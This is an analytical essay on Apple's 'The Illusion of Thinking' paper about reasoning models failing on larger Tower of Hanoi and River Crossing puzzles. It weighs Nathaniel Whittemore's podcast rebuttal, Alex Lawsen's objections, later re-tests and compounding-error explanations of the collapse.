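# Nathaniel Whittemore on Apple's "Illusion of Thinking" paper and the limits of AI reasoning

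## What did Apple's paper test, and what did it find?

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper on AI "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. It reported that these models fail completely on puzzles beyond a certain size. Nathaniel Whittemore, who hosts the AI news and analysis podcast *The AI Daily Brief*, replied in an episode called *No, Apple's New AI Paper Doesn't Undermine Reasoning Models*. He thought some of the conclusions about the limits of reasoning were misleading and that businesses care more about what the tools can do. AI Engineer, a conference that lists him as a speaker, describes him as the founder and chief executive of Superintelligent and says his work centres on how companies adopt AI.

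### Reasoning models and token budgets

A language model writes text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of everything before it. A standard model answers more or less directly. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long working before it answers, often trying one approach, checking it and dropping it for another. This working is called the reasoning trace. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes such traces as "streams of synthetic text", which is a fair caution, since a trace can look like a person thinking on paper whether or not anything similar is happening in the model.

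OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in autumn 2024. By the following summer, such models had become key to recent progress in generative AI, including AI agents, according to Tech Brew's *Apple caused an industry stir with paper challenging reasoning models* (2025). A paper about their limits was therefore likely to attract attention.

Long traces cost computing time. Whoever runs a model therefore sets a token budget, the most text that the model may produce for one answer, and the trace and the answer both have to fit inside it. A model that reaches the limit stops there, finished or not. (Apple's authors write "large reasoning model" for a reasoning model and "non-thinking" for a standard one.)

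### Why puzzles

AI researchers usually measure reasoning models on established math and coding tests. Shojaee and colleagues objected to these tests for two reasons. The problems or their solutions may have appeared in a model's training text, which researchers call contamination, so a high score may partly reflect memory. The tests also score only the final answer, not the quality of the reasoning trace. Shojaee's team wanted tasks that they could make gradually harder without changing the rules, and in which a program could check every step. They chose four puzzles, each with a size, N, that sets its difficulty.

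The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and N disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to rebuild the stack on the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This requires moving the top N − 1 disks to the second peg, moving the largest disk to the third, and then moving the other N − 1 disks on top of it. The same method works for any number of disks, but each extra disk doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one. The minimum is therefore 2^N − 1 moves: 7 for three disks, 31 for five, 127 for seven, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

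In Checker Jumping, N red checkers and N blue checkers are lined up in a row with one empty square between the two colours, and the solver has to swap the two groups. A checker can slide forward into the empty square or jump forward over one checker of the other colour to reach it, but it cannot move backward. The shortest solution takes (N + 1)^2 − 1 moves, which is 120 moves for ten checkers of each colour.

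In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a boat that holds two people, or three in the larger versions. No actor may be with somebody else's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless their own agent is there too. With three pairs, the solution takes 11 crossings. In Blocks World, N lettered blocks start in two stacks and must be rearranged into a single stack that alternates between blocks from the two. Only the top block of a stack can be moved. In both puzzles, the number of moves grows roughly in proportion to N.

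### The experiment

Apple's researchers compared pairs of closely related models, one with reasoning and one without. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with its reasoning switched on or off. DeepSeek's R1 is a reasoning model, and its V3 is the standard counterpart. The researchers chose these models because outsiders can read their reasoning traces. They also used OpenAI's o3-mini, whose traces OpenAI hides, where they needed only the final accuracy.

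Each model attempted each puzzle 25 times at each size. The Claude and DeepSeek models had a budget of 64,000 tokens. The instructions included the rules, a small worked example, and a request for the complete list of moves. A program extracted the list from the answer and passed it to a simulator, which played the moves in order, checked that each was legal, and compared the final position with the goal. A Tower of Hanoi solution did not have to be the shortest possible. One illegal move anywhere made the whole attempt a failure, so a model that got the first 126 of 127 moves right scored the same as a model that got none. The simulator also recorded where the first wrong move came, which is some of the most informative data in the paper.

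### Three ranges of difficulty

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared each pair at equal amounts of computation and found three ranges of puzzle size. On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did better than the reasoning models. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better, so the extra text helped. On larger puzzles, both kinds of model fell to zero accuracy, which is the accuracy collapse.

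Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi fell early and steeply. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Gary Marcus, a scientist and author who has long criticised language models and who welcomed the paper, highlighted that Claude's accuracy was under 80% on seven disks and that it found almost no correct solutions on eight. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk attempts, and its accuracy collapsed at nine.

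Claude's traces differed across the three ranges. On easy puzzles, the correct solution tended to appear early, but the model then went on to produce wrong ones, which researchers call overthinking. The paper prints a trace for the two-disk Tower of Hanoi, which needs three moves. Claude wrote the correct moves, then went through the same solution six more times, at one point considering whether the stated goal contained a typing error. On medium puzzles, wrong attempts tended to come first and the correct solution later. With eight or more disks, the traces contained almost nothing correct.

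The stranger finding was how the length of the traces changed. As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote more, as expected, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, although they were well below the token budget. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a basic limit on how far such models can scale their effort. They first described the pattern as consistent across all three reasoning models, then in a revised version of the paper as common to most of the experiments. The weaker claim still stands, but token counts alone cannot show why a trace is short.

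### Handing over the algorithm

In a further experiment, the researchers added a complete recursive procedure for the Tower of Hanoi to the instructions, so the models only had to carry out the steps. They expected this to help a good deal, since following a procedure should take far less work than devising one. But the models still collapsed at roughly the same number of disks, and the revised paper reports the same result for Checker Jumping.

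Iman Mirzadeh, one of the two lead authors, singled out this experiment when Marcus asked about the paper. The Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise with solutions widely available online, and in the two-disk trace Claude recites the recursive method without having been given it. A model that already knows the method gains little from being told it, so the experiment tells us little about whether these models can discover one. It does suggest that they have trouble carrying out a long procedure without error. "The Illusion of Thinking" draws much the same conclusion, finding weakness in how the models execute and check steps as well as in how they search for a strategy.

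### Long runs in one puzzle, early errors in another

The length of the solution only partly explained which puzzles Claude failed. It had near-perfect accuracy on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. On the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, its first error often came around move 100, while in River Crossing it could get no further than about the fourth move.

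Claude made mistakes even on the simplest River Crossing puzzle, which has two pairs. In a printed trace, it rejected several legal positions as violations of the rule about agents, then presented a sequence as correct even though its third move broke that rule.

Shojaee and colleagues suggest that examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs are scarce on the web, so the models had seldom encountered them in training. They considered whether the cause was that River Crossing offers more choices at each step, but rejected this for puzzles this small because three pairs have far fewer possible solutions than eight disks. Their own explanation is plausible, but it is a guess, as nobody outside the companies could check what the models were trained on. It also conflicts with their reason for using puzzles, which was to avoid tests that reward memory, because it attributes the widest gap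 in their results to what the models had probably memorised.

Models were also inconsistent within a single puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, they sometimes went wrong before move 50 with twelve disks, yet got past move 100 with ten. The same method solves both, and a program following it would not go wrong sooner just because the tower was taller.

Random sampling was one possible cause of the collapse. Language models usually pick each token with some randomness, so a long answer has many chances to go wrong. For the revised paper, Apple's researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness turned off, so that it always took the most probable token. The collapse still occurred, and in the Tower of Hanoi it came one disk sooner, at eight. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but the model could still be slightly unreliable at every step.

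### The title and the conclusions

"The Illusion of Thinking" draws narrower conclusions than its title, which suggests that reasoning models do not think. It concludes that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds", where generalizable means that a method that works on small cases also works on larger ones. It adds that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers" to this kind of reasoning. The abstract criticises models that "reason inconsistently across puzzles", which implies that they do some reasoning, and it acknowledges that the extra steps help on puzzles of medium complexity.

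Mirzadeh was blunter in his message to Marcus. He denied that the team expected the models to have no limits, a standard no human could meet. But from what the team had seen in the traces, he wrote, "their process is not logical and intelligent". This claim about the process goes beyond what the accuracy figures can establish. In December 2025, Mirzadeh and Farajtabar presented their work on reasoning in *Beyond Benchmarks* at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and the summary of their talk went back to the three ranges of difficulty.

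"The Illusion of Thinking" also includes a short statement of its limits. The four puzzles test a narrow slice of reasoning and may not represent real-world problems or ones that require a lot of knowledge. Most of the experiments used closed commercial models through their public interfaces, so the researchers could not examine how the models worked internally. The method also assumes that a program can check each step perfectly, which is true of moving disks between pegs but much less true of a legal argument or a business plan. This last limit matters for anyone applying the results to office work. The statement does not include the flaws that critics soon alleged in the experiments, among them that some answers were too long for the token budget.

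### Just before Apple's conference

Little of this caution remained as the paper spread quickly on X. It had come out shortly before the Worldwide Developers Conference, Apple's annual June event for presenting new software. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not?* quotes the software maker Ruben Hassid, whose reaction was of a widely read kind. He wrote that Apple had "just proved" that these models "don't actually reason at all". Some press coverage was no more careful. MacRumors' *Apple Research Questions AI Reasoning Models Just Days Before WWDC* (2025) reported that the findings suggested the systems "aren't truly reasoning at all" and relied on sophisticated pattern matching. Whittemore read the paper's argument the same way in his episode notes. Tech Brew reported that Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, complained on LinkedIn that people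 were vastly overstating the conclusions.

The timing also drew suspicion. Apple had no large flagship model to compete with those of OpenAI and Google, and observers expected the conference to be thin on AI. According to VentureBeat, some critics on X suggested that Apple was trying to lower expectations for a technology in which it had fallen behind. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *Reasoning About the Reasoning of Reasoning Models*, called the timing "fairly convenient" for Apple, but said he was not questioning whether the research was legitimate or even correct. Nobody in this coverage produced evidence that Apple had timed the release, and the timing would not change the test results.

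## What did Whittemore conclude from the paper?

Whittemore concluded that Apple's paper does not undermine reasoning models, and that these tools are changing work whether or not they "really" reason. He made the case in a podcast episode on 10 June 2025. A video version, listed for the following day, has a bolder title: "The Illusion of [Good] Thinking: Why You Can Safely Ignore Apple's New AI Paper". This account is based on the two titles and the podcast's show notes. The notes are a paragraph of publicity written in the third person, and they give his position but few of his reasons.

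Whittemore takes the paper to argue that language models only match patterns, and he considers some conclusions about the limits of reasoning misleading. He says businesses care more about what the tools can do than about what to call it. He also says the tools are already transforming work, and that "academic skepticism" from Apple does not change this.

### His summary of the paper

According to the show notes, "The Illusion of Thinking" argues that language models "aren't genuinely reasoning but just pattern-matching". Ruben Hassid had made a similar claim in an X post quoted by VentureBeat, saying that the models do not reason and that "they just memorize patterns really well".

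Shojaee and colleagues were more careful. Their abstract ends by saying that the results raise "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities", but does not answer them. Their firm claims concern performance, specifically which kind of model does better on puzzles of each size and where both kinds fail. They also report limits in "exact computation", meaning that the models do not reliably follow a procedure even when given one. Dubach (2025), in *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, published two days after Whittemore's episode, identified the same points as the paper's main lessons: the three ranges of difficulty, the models' shrinking effort near the collapse and the failure of a supplied algorithm to help.

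Whittemore had some basis for the stronger reading. Apple's title suggests it, and Mirzadeh came close to it when he told Marcus that the models' process was not logical or intelligent. But this part of the case has the least evidence, and much of Whittemore's reply depends on treating it as the whole case. "But does it even matter?" would be a reasonable response if the paper were only about whether the word "reasoning" fits, but it is a weak response to the finding that Claude solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time and the eight-disk version almost never.

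### Which conclusions did he find misleading?

According to the show notes, Whittemore "debunks some misleading conclusions about reasoning limits". The notes do not identify these conclusions or say who drew them. If he meant the posts announcing that Apple had disproved AI reasoning, he was right, and others who took the paper seriously agreed. 9to5Mac's *Apple's LLM study draws an important distinction about reasoning models* said the reactions made it sound as if the paper had "just toppled the entire LLM industry", which it called far from true. If he meant Apple's own conclusions, he needed to find a fault in the experiments or in the researchers' inferences from them.

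People had begun to allege such faults by the time he published. S&P Global (2025) dates the paper's release to 6 June, and Evans (2025), a technology analyst, called it the week's viral AI research paper in a newsletter dated 8 June. On 10 June, the same day as Whittemore's episode, another podcast, Everyday AI, released *Apple's Weaponized Research*, whose listed topics include the token limits in the Tower of Hanoi test and the restrictions on the models' use of tools. Marcus also discussed an anonymous X account's objection that ordinary people have limits much like those Apple found in the models.

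Whittemore may have used any of these objections on air, but his notes mention none of them, so crediting him with them would be guesswork. He is even less likely to have drawn on the best-known written reply, "The Illusion of The Illusion of Thinking", by Alex Lawsen with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 as co-author. VentureBeat presented that reply as new in an article that already looked back on the first wave of reactions. By 15 June there were enough replies that someone had written an essay answering seven of them, which the software developer Simon Willison shared on his blog. Whittemore was speaking four days after Apple's paper came out, so it would be a mistake, though an easy one, to read the later dispute back into his episode, "No, Apple's New AI Paper Doesn't Undermine Reasoning Models".

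### Labels and capabilities

Whittemore has a good case about the label "reasoning." Siegler also thought that attacking reasoning models on this ground was mostly a semantic argument. He accepted that they do not reason as people do, and described what they do as deduction and pattern-matching on an enormous scale. The economist Joshua Gans wrote in *Working within Reason* that reasoning models had transformed his working life. Since their release, he had produced several more research papers with AI involved from the start, with two published and six submitted to journals. Readers can judge the quality of those papers without first settling what reasoning is.

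But Siegler also found the near-total collapse at a certain threshold far more interesting than the argument over words, and thought it was obviously a problem for scaling. Gans praised what current models had done for him, but in the same piece he introduced Apple's paper as showing some of their limits.

They were right to separate the two matters, because how often a model completes a task correctly is a measure of its capability. Shojaee's team counted correct solutions, and the count would be the same whether people called the process reasoning or pattern-matching. So when Whittemore says that the business world "cares less about semantics and more about capabilities", he gives businesses a reason to look at Apple's results.

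They have a financial reason too. In IT Pro's *Are reasoning models fundamentally flawed?*, a podcast for business technology professionals, Rory Bathgate pointed out that AI developers were selling reasoning models as the go-to solution for the most complex business problems, at a higher price per use than standard models. On Apple's puzzles, the extra reasoning helped only at medium difficulty. A company that assumes more reasoning always means better answers could buy the wrong model.

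People also expect a model that reasons to be able to apply its method to larger problems. A person who understands how to move five disks can move eight, given enough patience, because the method is the same. A model's success on small cases is good evidence about larger ones if it has a general method, but may be very weak evidence if it relies on something closer to recall. A firm that tried Claude on five disks would have seen near-perfect results and might reasonably have trusted it with eight. So even a buyer with no interest in the philosophy has a reason to ask whether a model's method carries over, which is much of what people mean when they ask whether it reasons.

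Whittemore could reply that companies should find this out by trying the models on their own work. That would fit the advice he had given two weeks earlier in *The AI Daily Brief (Formerly The AI Breakdown)*, where he told listeners to match a new model to a particular use rather than compare scores on general benchmarks. Apple's results support that advice. Claude's breaking point varied so much from one puzzle to another that nobody can use the paper to predict where a model will start to fail on a company's own task, such as processing invoices. The paper does give a company good reason to test a model on cases as large as the real ones.

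### Does usefulness answer the finding?

Finally, Whittemore argues that the tools are transforming work regardless. The show notes for the Apple episode give no examples, but he covered some elsewhere that month. On 5 June, he discussed how Morgan Stanley had used AI to update millions of lines of COBOL, an old programming language, saving its developers thousands of hours. Later in June, he reported on a survey of more than 130 executives at billion-dollar companies by the consulting firm KPMG, which found that full deployments of AI agents had tripled from one quarter to the next.

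These examples support his claim about work, but they don't address Apple's claim about failure. Most evidence of usefulness comes from tasks that people chose to give the models, and people tend to keep giving them the tasks that turn out well. A tool can save a lot of time on those tasks and still fail on slightly larger ones. The survey figure is even weaker evidence because it measures how many companies deployed agents, not how often the agents did the work correctly.

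The COBOL example does count against a careless reading of the paper, in which a long task has to be a single long answer. Updating millions of lines of code is a much bigger job than moving eight disks, but programmers can divide it into pieces, test each piece and correct the mistakes, whereas Apple's simulator rejected a whole answer for one illegal move. The collapse therefore matters much less to companies that can break up the work and check it as they go than to those that want a model to run through a long procedure unsupervised.

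Whittemore is therefore right that the paper doesn't make these models less useful for what people already do with them, and Apple's researchers did not claim that it did. He would need a different argument to show that their finding is wrong, or that it is irrelevant to the work companies will try to give the models next.

### "Doesn't undermine" and "safely ignore"

The podcast title is easy to defend because it makes a much weaker claim than the paper's title. Reasoning models could still be useful even if every experiment was sound and the paper was entirely right about where they fail. Apple's researchers found that these models did better than standard models on medium-sized puzzles.

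The video's title is much harder to justify. Apple's paper is safe to ignore only if nothing in it would change what a reader does. That was probably true for many people who saw the video, since somebody who uses a chatbot to draft emails loses little by skipping a paper that tests models on puzzles like Tower of Hanoi. But it wasn't true for a company deciding whether to pay for reasoning on simple requests, or for an engineer building an agent that has to carry out a long procedure without a mistake. The bracketed "Good" is also a jibe at the quality of Apple's thinking, and the show notes contain no argument to support it. Whittemore may have been more measured in the video itself, since titles have to attract clicks.

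Other commentators accepted only the weaker claim. 9to5Mac thought the paper mattered because it might be the best attempt yet to bring an old debate among machine-learning researchers to a wider public. Willison (2025), in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, was less impressed but still treated the failings as real. He had skimmed the paper and saw it as a more thorough example of the many trick questions that expose failings in language models.

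Some business advice went too far the other way. On the day of Whittemore's episode, Ambrosino (2025), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, told listeners that Apple had "blown the lid off" reasoning models, and called the discussion a must for anyone applying AI to a business. He described the models as highly inaccurate on many classes of complex problems. Apple tested four puzzles, which cannot support so broad a warning, though a list of successful deployments doesn't justify ignoring the results either.

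### His audience and his business

Whittemore's emphasis on business suits his audience. Most of the episodes around the Apple one were about companies, jobs and software development, although the show's official description ranges from creative tools to the risk that advanced AI could threaten human survival. Three days after the Apple episode, he argued that companies needed to move faster on AI because the next one or two years would decide the winners of the decade. Apple Podcasts has listed the show fourth in a chart of technology podcasts.

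Several sponsors named in the show notes sell to the same companies. KPMG advertised its AI services, Blitzy promised to build enterprise software "in days, not months", and Plumb offered an automation platform for AI consultants. Some sponsors also appear in the programme itself. Two guests from Blitzy joined Whittemore the day before the Apple episode to discuss how companies should organise their engineering teams, and he covered KPMG's survey of AI agents later in June.

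He has a more direct interest through Superintelligent, the company he founded and runs. The notes for the Apple episode advertise its Agent Readiness Audit and invite companies to request a score for how ready they are to use AI agents. His show notes were still advertising the company's services in June 2026, when they promoted "our new enterprise-grade AI training programs" at Superintelligent's web address. An executive who concluded from Apple's paper that reasoning models were a dead end would be less likely to buy the audit or the training.

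Listeners therefore have a reason to check his argument, but his interest does not make it wrong. Whether a bank should care about the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi does not depend on who sponsors the podcast. Apple's motives attracted at least as much suspicion, and they do not refute its paper either. Everyday AI listed "Strategic Corporate Propaganda in AI Research" among its topics alongside the token limits, but only the token limits bear on whether Apple's results are right.

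## Do the objections to the experiments hold up?

Some do. Critics found one clear mistake in Apple's experiments, a group of River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. They also fairly objected that listing hundreds of moves is an odd way to test whether a model knows a method. But the most popular objection, that the answers were too long for the token budget, is wrong for the puzzle sizes at which the models broke down. Later tests reproduced the Tower of Hanoi failures in other models, though they also suggest a more mundane cause than an inability to reason.

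Lawsen (2025) set out the main objections in a few pages in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Claude Opus did most of the writing. Lawsen supplied the idea, ran the experiments and spotted the River Crossing mistake. He thought Claude deserved to be first author, but he removed its name because the preprint site doesn't allow AI authors.

He has since said that he meant the comment as a joke, and The Decoder quoted him as finding its spread "kind of scary". Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him as saying that he intended "obvious satire" and realised he had "messed up" when a researcher told him that conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about that quality. Shin (2025) believed the comment was real and presented it to a machine-learning journal club as the work of Anthropic researchers. In a correction, Shin added that the satire worked because many researchers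 shared the concerns it raised about Apple's methods.

Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed the rebuttal as an "error-ridden joke". It did contain errors, but the corrected version answers its critics soberly and keeps its conclusion. Its objection about how many people fit in the boat could be right even if the rebuttal is a joke, so each objection has to be checked separately.

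### Were the answers too long?

Lawsen estimated that a model needs about ten tokens to write one Tower of Hanoi move, so the list for N disks takes roughly 10 × (2^N − 1) tokens. That is about 2,550 tokens for eight disks, 41,000 for twelve and 82,000 for thirteen. The twelve-disk list therefore fits within Apple's budget of 64,000 tokens if the reasoning trace is short enough, but the thirteen-disk list does not.

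The first version of the comment had a much more damaging estimate. It assumed that a model had to write out the whole list of moves so far at every step, which makes the text grow with the square of the number of moves. On that assumption the budget runs out at six or seven disks, close to where Claude began to fail. Readers pointed out that models go straight to the final list on large puzzles, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. He also corrected the text, which gave five tokens per move although the formulas used ten. The wrong assumption had come from a human who read the draft. Claude's own draft had assumed the simpler growth.

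The correction greatly weakens the objection, because the models collapsed at eight or nine disks, well below the limit. Lawsen fell back on the claim that models stop early because they judge the answer too long. He cited an X user's replication in which a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

Shojaee and colleagues conceded the point for the tallest towers and dropped everything above twelve disks from the revised paper. For smaller towers, they pointed out how early the first mistake came. With eight disks, the models typically went wrong around move 40 or 50 of 255. A model that stops to save space should leave a correct but incomplete list of moves, so a wrong move that early needs another explanation.

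Two re-tests support the original experiments. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 on up to eight disks with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and reports that the limit was not the main constraint. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) removed the need for a long answer. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. In ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, the model still failed consistently from about eight. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, with trouble starting at four disks. In most trials the pair made no illegal moves but got stuck in loops.

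Short requests rule out the length of a single answer as the cause, but accumulated slips could still explain it, because the model has to get all 255 moves right across the requests.

### River Crossing puzzles with no solution

Six or more pairs of actors and agents cannot cross the river without breaking the rules if the boat holds only three people. Apple's original experiment included such puzzles and scored every attempt at them as a failure. Lawsen was right about this, and it is his comment's best point. He also suggested that models lost marks for correctly recognising that the puzzles were impossible, but he gave no example of a model doing so.

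Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with six or more pairs, which were impossible to solve. They described the problem as a shift in "puzzle dynamics", which understates it. Their defence is stronger, because most of the models had already collapsed at three pairs, where the puzzle can be solved with a two-person boat. Removing the impossible puzzles doesn't change that result.

But not every reasoning model fails this way. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles, and it handled those with a two-person boat without much trouble. With a four-person boat, it solved puzzles of up to 100 pairs, which take nearly 200 crossings. It did worst on puzzles with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

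The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds because, with four seats, the rule that makes the puzzle hard never comes into play. Two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, repeatedly, without any actor leaving their own agent. With three seats, the pairs have to split up, and the solver has to plan. Still, Gemini kept a simple routine going for almost 200 moves, so a long answer alone does not make a model fail.

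### Is the number of moves a fair measure of difficulty?

Lawsen objected that Apple treated a puzzle as harder when its solution was longer. Tower of Hanoi solutions are long, but the standard method determines every move, so solving it requires no search. Blocks World solutions are much shorter, but each step offers many more choices. A specialised program can easily find a reasonably short solution, but finding the shortest is "NP-hard", meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

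He also noticed that Apple's instructions for Blocks World asked for the *minimum* sequence of moves, although the simulator accepted any valid one. A model that took the instructions literally would have attempted a harder problem than the one Apple scored. The revised paper omits the word "minimum" from the instruction but still describes the puzzle's objective as using the fewest moves.

The objection is sound for comparisons between puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues largely accept it. They now say they use size mainly to follow a model's behaviour within one puzzle. But the objection doesn't do much to explain the errors on the Tower of Hanoi, because if every move is trivial, getting the fortieth one wrong is harder to excuse. And River Crossing with three pairs is short but does require search, so by Lawsen's own argument, failing it would point to a real weakness in reasoning.

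### Writing a program instead

For his own test, Lawsen asked for a function in Lua, a programming language, that would print the solution for 15 disks. That solution has 32,767 moves and would take over 300,000 tokens to write out. He reported "very high accuracy" from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, all in under 5,000 tokens. He gave no percentages, and he admitted in a footnote that he could not afford enough trials for a firm statistical result.

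The Decoder reported that Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made a broader version of the argument. A language model with a simple tool for running code can solve these puzzles, and ordinary chatbots already have such tools. Chan asked why anyone should judge the model without them.

Gary Marcus answers this in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, the essay that Willison shared. He wrote that a student in a maths exam could complain that software does integration instantly, but the teacher wants to know whether the student understands integration. Shojaee and colleagues later used nearly the same comparison. They added that programs for these puzzles are probably in the models' training text, so a model that produces one may just be recalling it.

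That is a good reply to Lawsen's test, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. A fairer test would ask for a program for an unfamiliar puzzle. But Apple's team then overreached by asking how anyone could expect a model to write complex code if it cannot reliably carry out a sequence of steps by itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could almost never list the moves for eight disks, yet in Lawsen's test it was among the models that wrote a working program for fifteen. So a model can write a program that solves a puzzle without being able to list the moves reliably itself, at least when the puzzle is familiar.

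Apple's experiment with supplied algorithms has a weakness here too. The Tower of Hanoi procedure produces each move in turn, but the Checker Jumping procedure tries possible moves and backs up when it gets stuck, so a model following it still has to do the whole search. The models' failure to benefit from the Checker Jumping procedure is therefore poor evidence that they cannot carry out prescribed steps.

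### Small errors in long answers

A model could use the correct method and still fail because it occasionally makes a mistake carrying it out. If it gets each move wrong with probability e, independently of the others, its chance of completing M moves without a mistake is (1 − e)^M. Lawsen did a similar calculation for tokens. At 99.99% accuracy per token, the chance of 10,000 correct tokens in a row is under 37%. At ten tokens per move, this is about the same as a 0.1% error rate per move on the ten-disk tower.

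| Disks | Moves | Chance of a flawless solution at 0.1% error per move | At 1% error per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | under 0.01% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | practically zero |

So a steep fall in accuracy does not require a sudden loss of ability. Each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success, which makes a low chance very low. DeepSeek-R1's results look much like this. Its 18.2% success rate at eight disks would predict about 3% at nine, or less than one success in 25 attempts, and its accuracy did collapse at nine.

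Claude's results don't fit a constant error rate so well. Even if it had solved 80% of its seven-disk puzzles, a constant rate would predict about 64% at eight disks, and it solved almost none. Its first mistake on ten disks often came around move 100, which suggests an error rate near 1% per move. At that rate it would have failed about a quarter of its five-disk puzzles, but it solved nearly all of them. It behaved as if each move was more likely to go wrong on taller towers. Rare slips also can't explain why it failed an 11-move River Crossing puzzle, since an error rate of 0.1% per move would give it a 99% chance of success.

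Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant, independent error rate fits poorly. They traced the errors to attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weigh earlier tokens when it produces the next one. In their account, tiny inaccuracies in attention build up as the text gets longer and tend to push in the same direction. The model chooses a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. Accuracy therefore stays near 100% for a while and then drops faster than a constant, independent error rate would predict.

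Their formula has two adjustable numbers: r, the amount of noise, and q, the number of directions an error can plausibly take. When q is 2, it reduces to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)), where c is the length of the task. If accuracy is 80% at 127 moves, this formula gives 33% at 255, while a constant error rate gives 64%. The 33% is closer to Claude's near-zero result, but still well above it.

To test the idea, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for the first c moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. They shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution would not work, and gave the models a rule for which disk to move at each step. They usually took 200 samples for each value of c. Accuracy collapsed as c grew, much as Apple had found, and the results fitted the formula. They concluded that accumulated random error caused the collapse, since the rule left the models no strategy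 to work out.

I would not treat that as a refutation of Apple, but as the best available account of one of its results.

Shojaee's team had also blamed part of the collapse on execution, so the two sides now disagree largely over whether failing to follow a known rule for long enough counts as a failure of reasoning. Raju and Netrapalli disclose that Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models. Their formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, possibly because the model switched methods as the numbers got longer. The formula fitted once they made the model use a single method.

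None of these calculations explains why the models wrote less as the puzzles became harder. Chan thought the models showed good judgement in looking for an alternative to thousands of error-prone steps. That may be true of a 15-disk tower, but it is less convincing for short requests. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for a few moves at a time, Gemini still used fewer tokens per request once the puzzle was too hard for it to solve. Yet the paired copies kept writing at length while they failed. The decline seems to depend on the set-up, which is evidence against a fixed limit on effort, but its cause is unknown.

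### Marcus's other answers, and Willison's response

Marcus accepted that most of the seven objections contained some truth. He agreed that the longest Tower of Hanoi answers would not fit within the models' output limit and that Apple should have dealt with this, but noted that eight disks were well within the limit. When critics objected that people also struggle with such puzzles, he replied that we build calculators because they don't make our mistakes. Some also complained that an intern had written the paper. He dismissed this as a personal attack and pointed out that she shared the lead role with Mirzadeh.

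He wrote that bigger models might well do better, but that nobody can tell in advance which model is big enough for which task. In the Tower of Hanoi, success with six disks was no sign that a model would still succeed with eight. This is his most useful answer for anyone who has to rely on a model. He conceded that four puzzles were few and that the Tower of Hanoi was an imperfect choice, but thought the results agreed with dozens of earlier papers. He also asked why, if the weakness was already known, people thought these models would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities.

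Willison differed with Marcus there. He cared about whether language models were useful once people understood their limits, not whether they led to AGI, and he found reasoning models even more interesting when combined with tools. Marcus replied that he could accept some usefulness and still challenge claims that AGI was imminent. They were mostly answering different questions. Willison also said the puzzles grew until the models ran out of tokens, but running out of tokens did not cause the eight-disk failures.

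### Which findings survive?

The finding that models collapse on the Tower of Hanoi holds up for the models Apple tested when they have to list every move without tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro also failed, at around eight disks, in the step-by-step re-test. Results from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 support the claim that giving a model the procedure doesn't prevent the collapse, though only for the Tower of Hanoi.

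For newer models, the evidence is broader but less precise. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 on nine puzzles, among them the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and Checker Jumping. They report that accuracy was high on small puzzles but fell abruptly beyond a threshold that varied with the task, often by more than 50 percentage points or per cent. Longer reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy.

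They take abrupt drops as a sign of pattern-matching because they expect real reasoning to decline gradually. But they also give the compounding-error formula and say that it leads to a sharp collapse, so an abrupt drop can't be used to distinguish pattern-matching from real reasoning. Their results support the claim that models newer than those Apple tested have thresholds, but not that those thresholds have stayed at eight disks.

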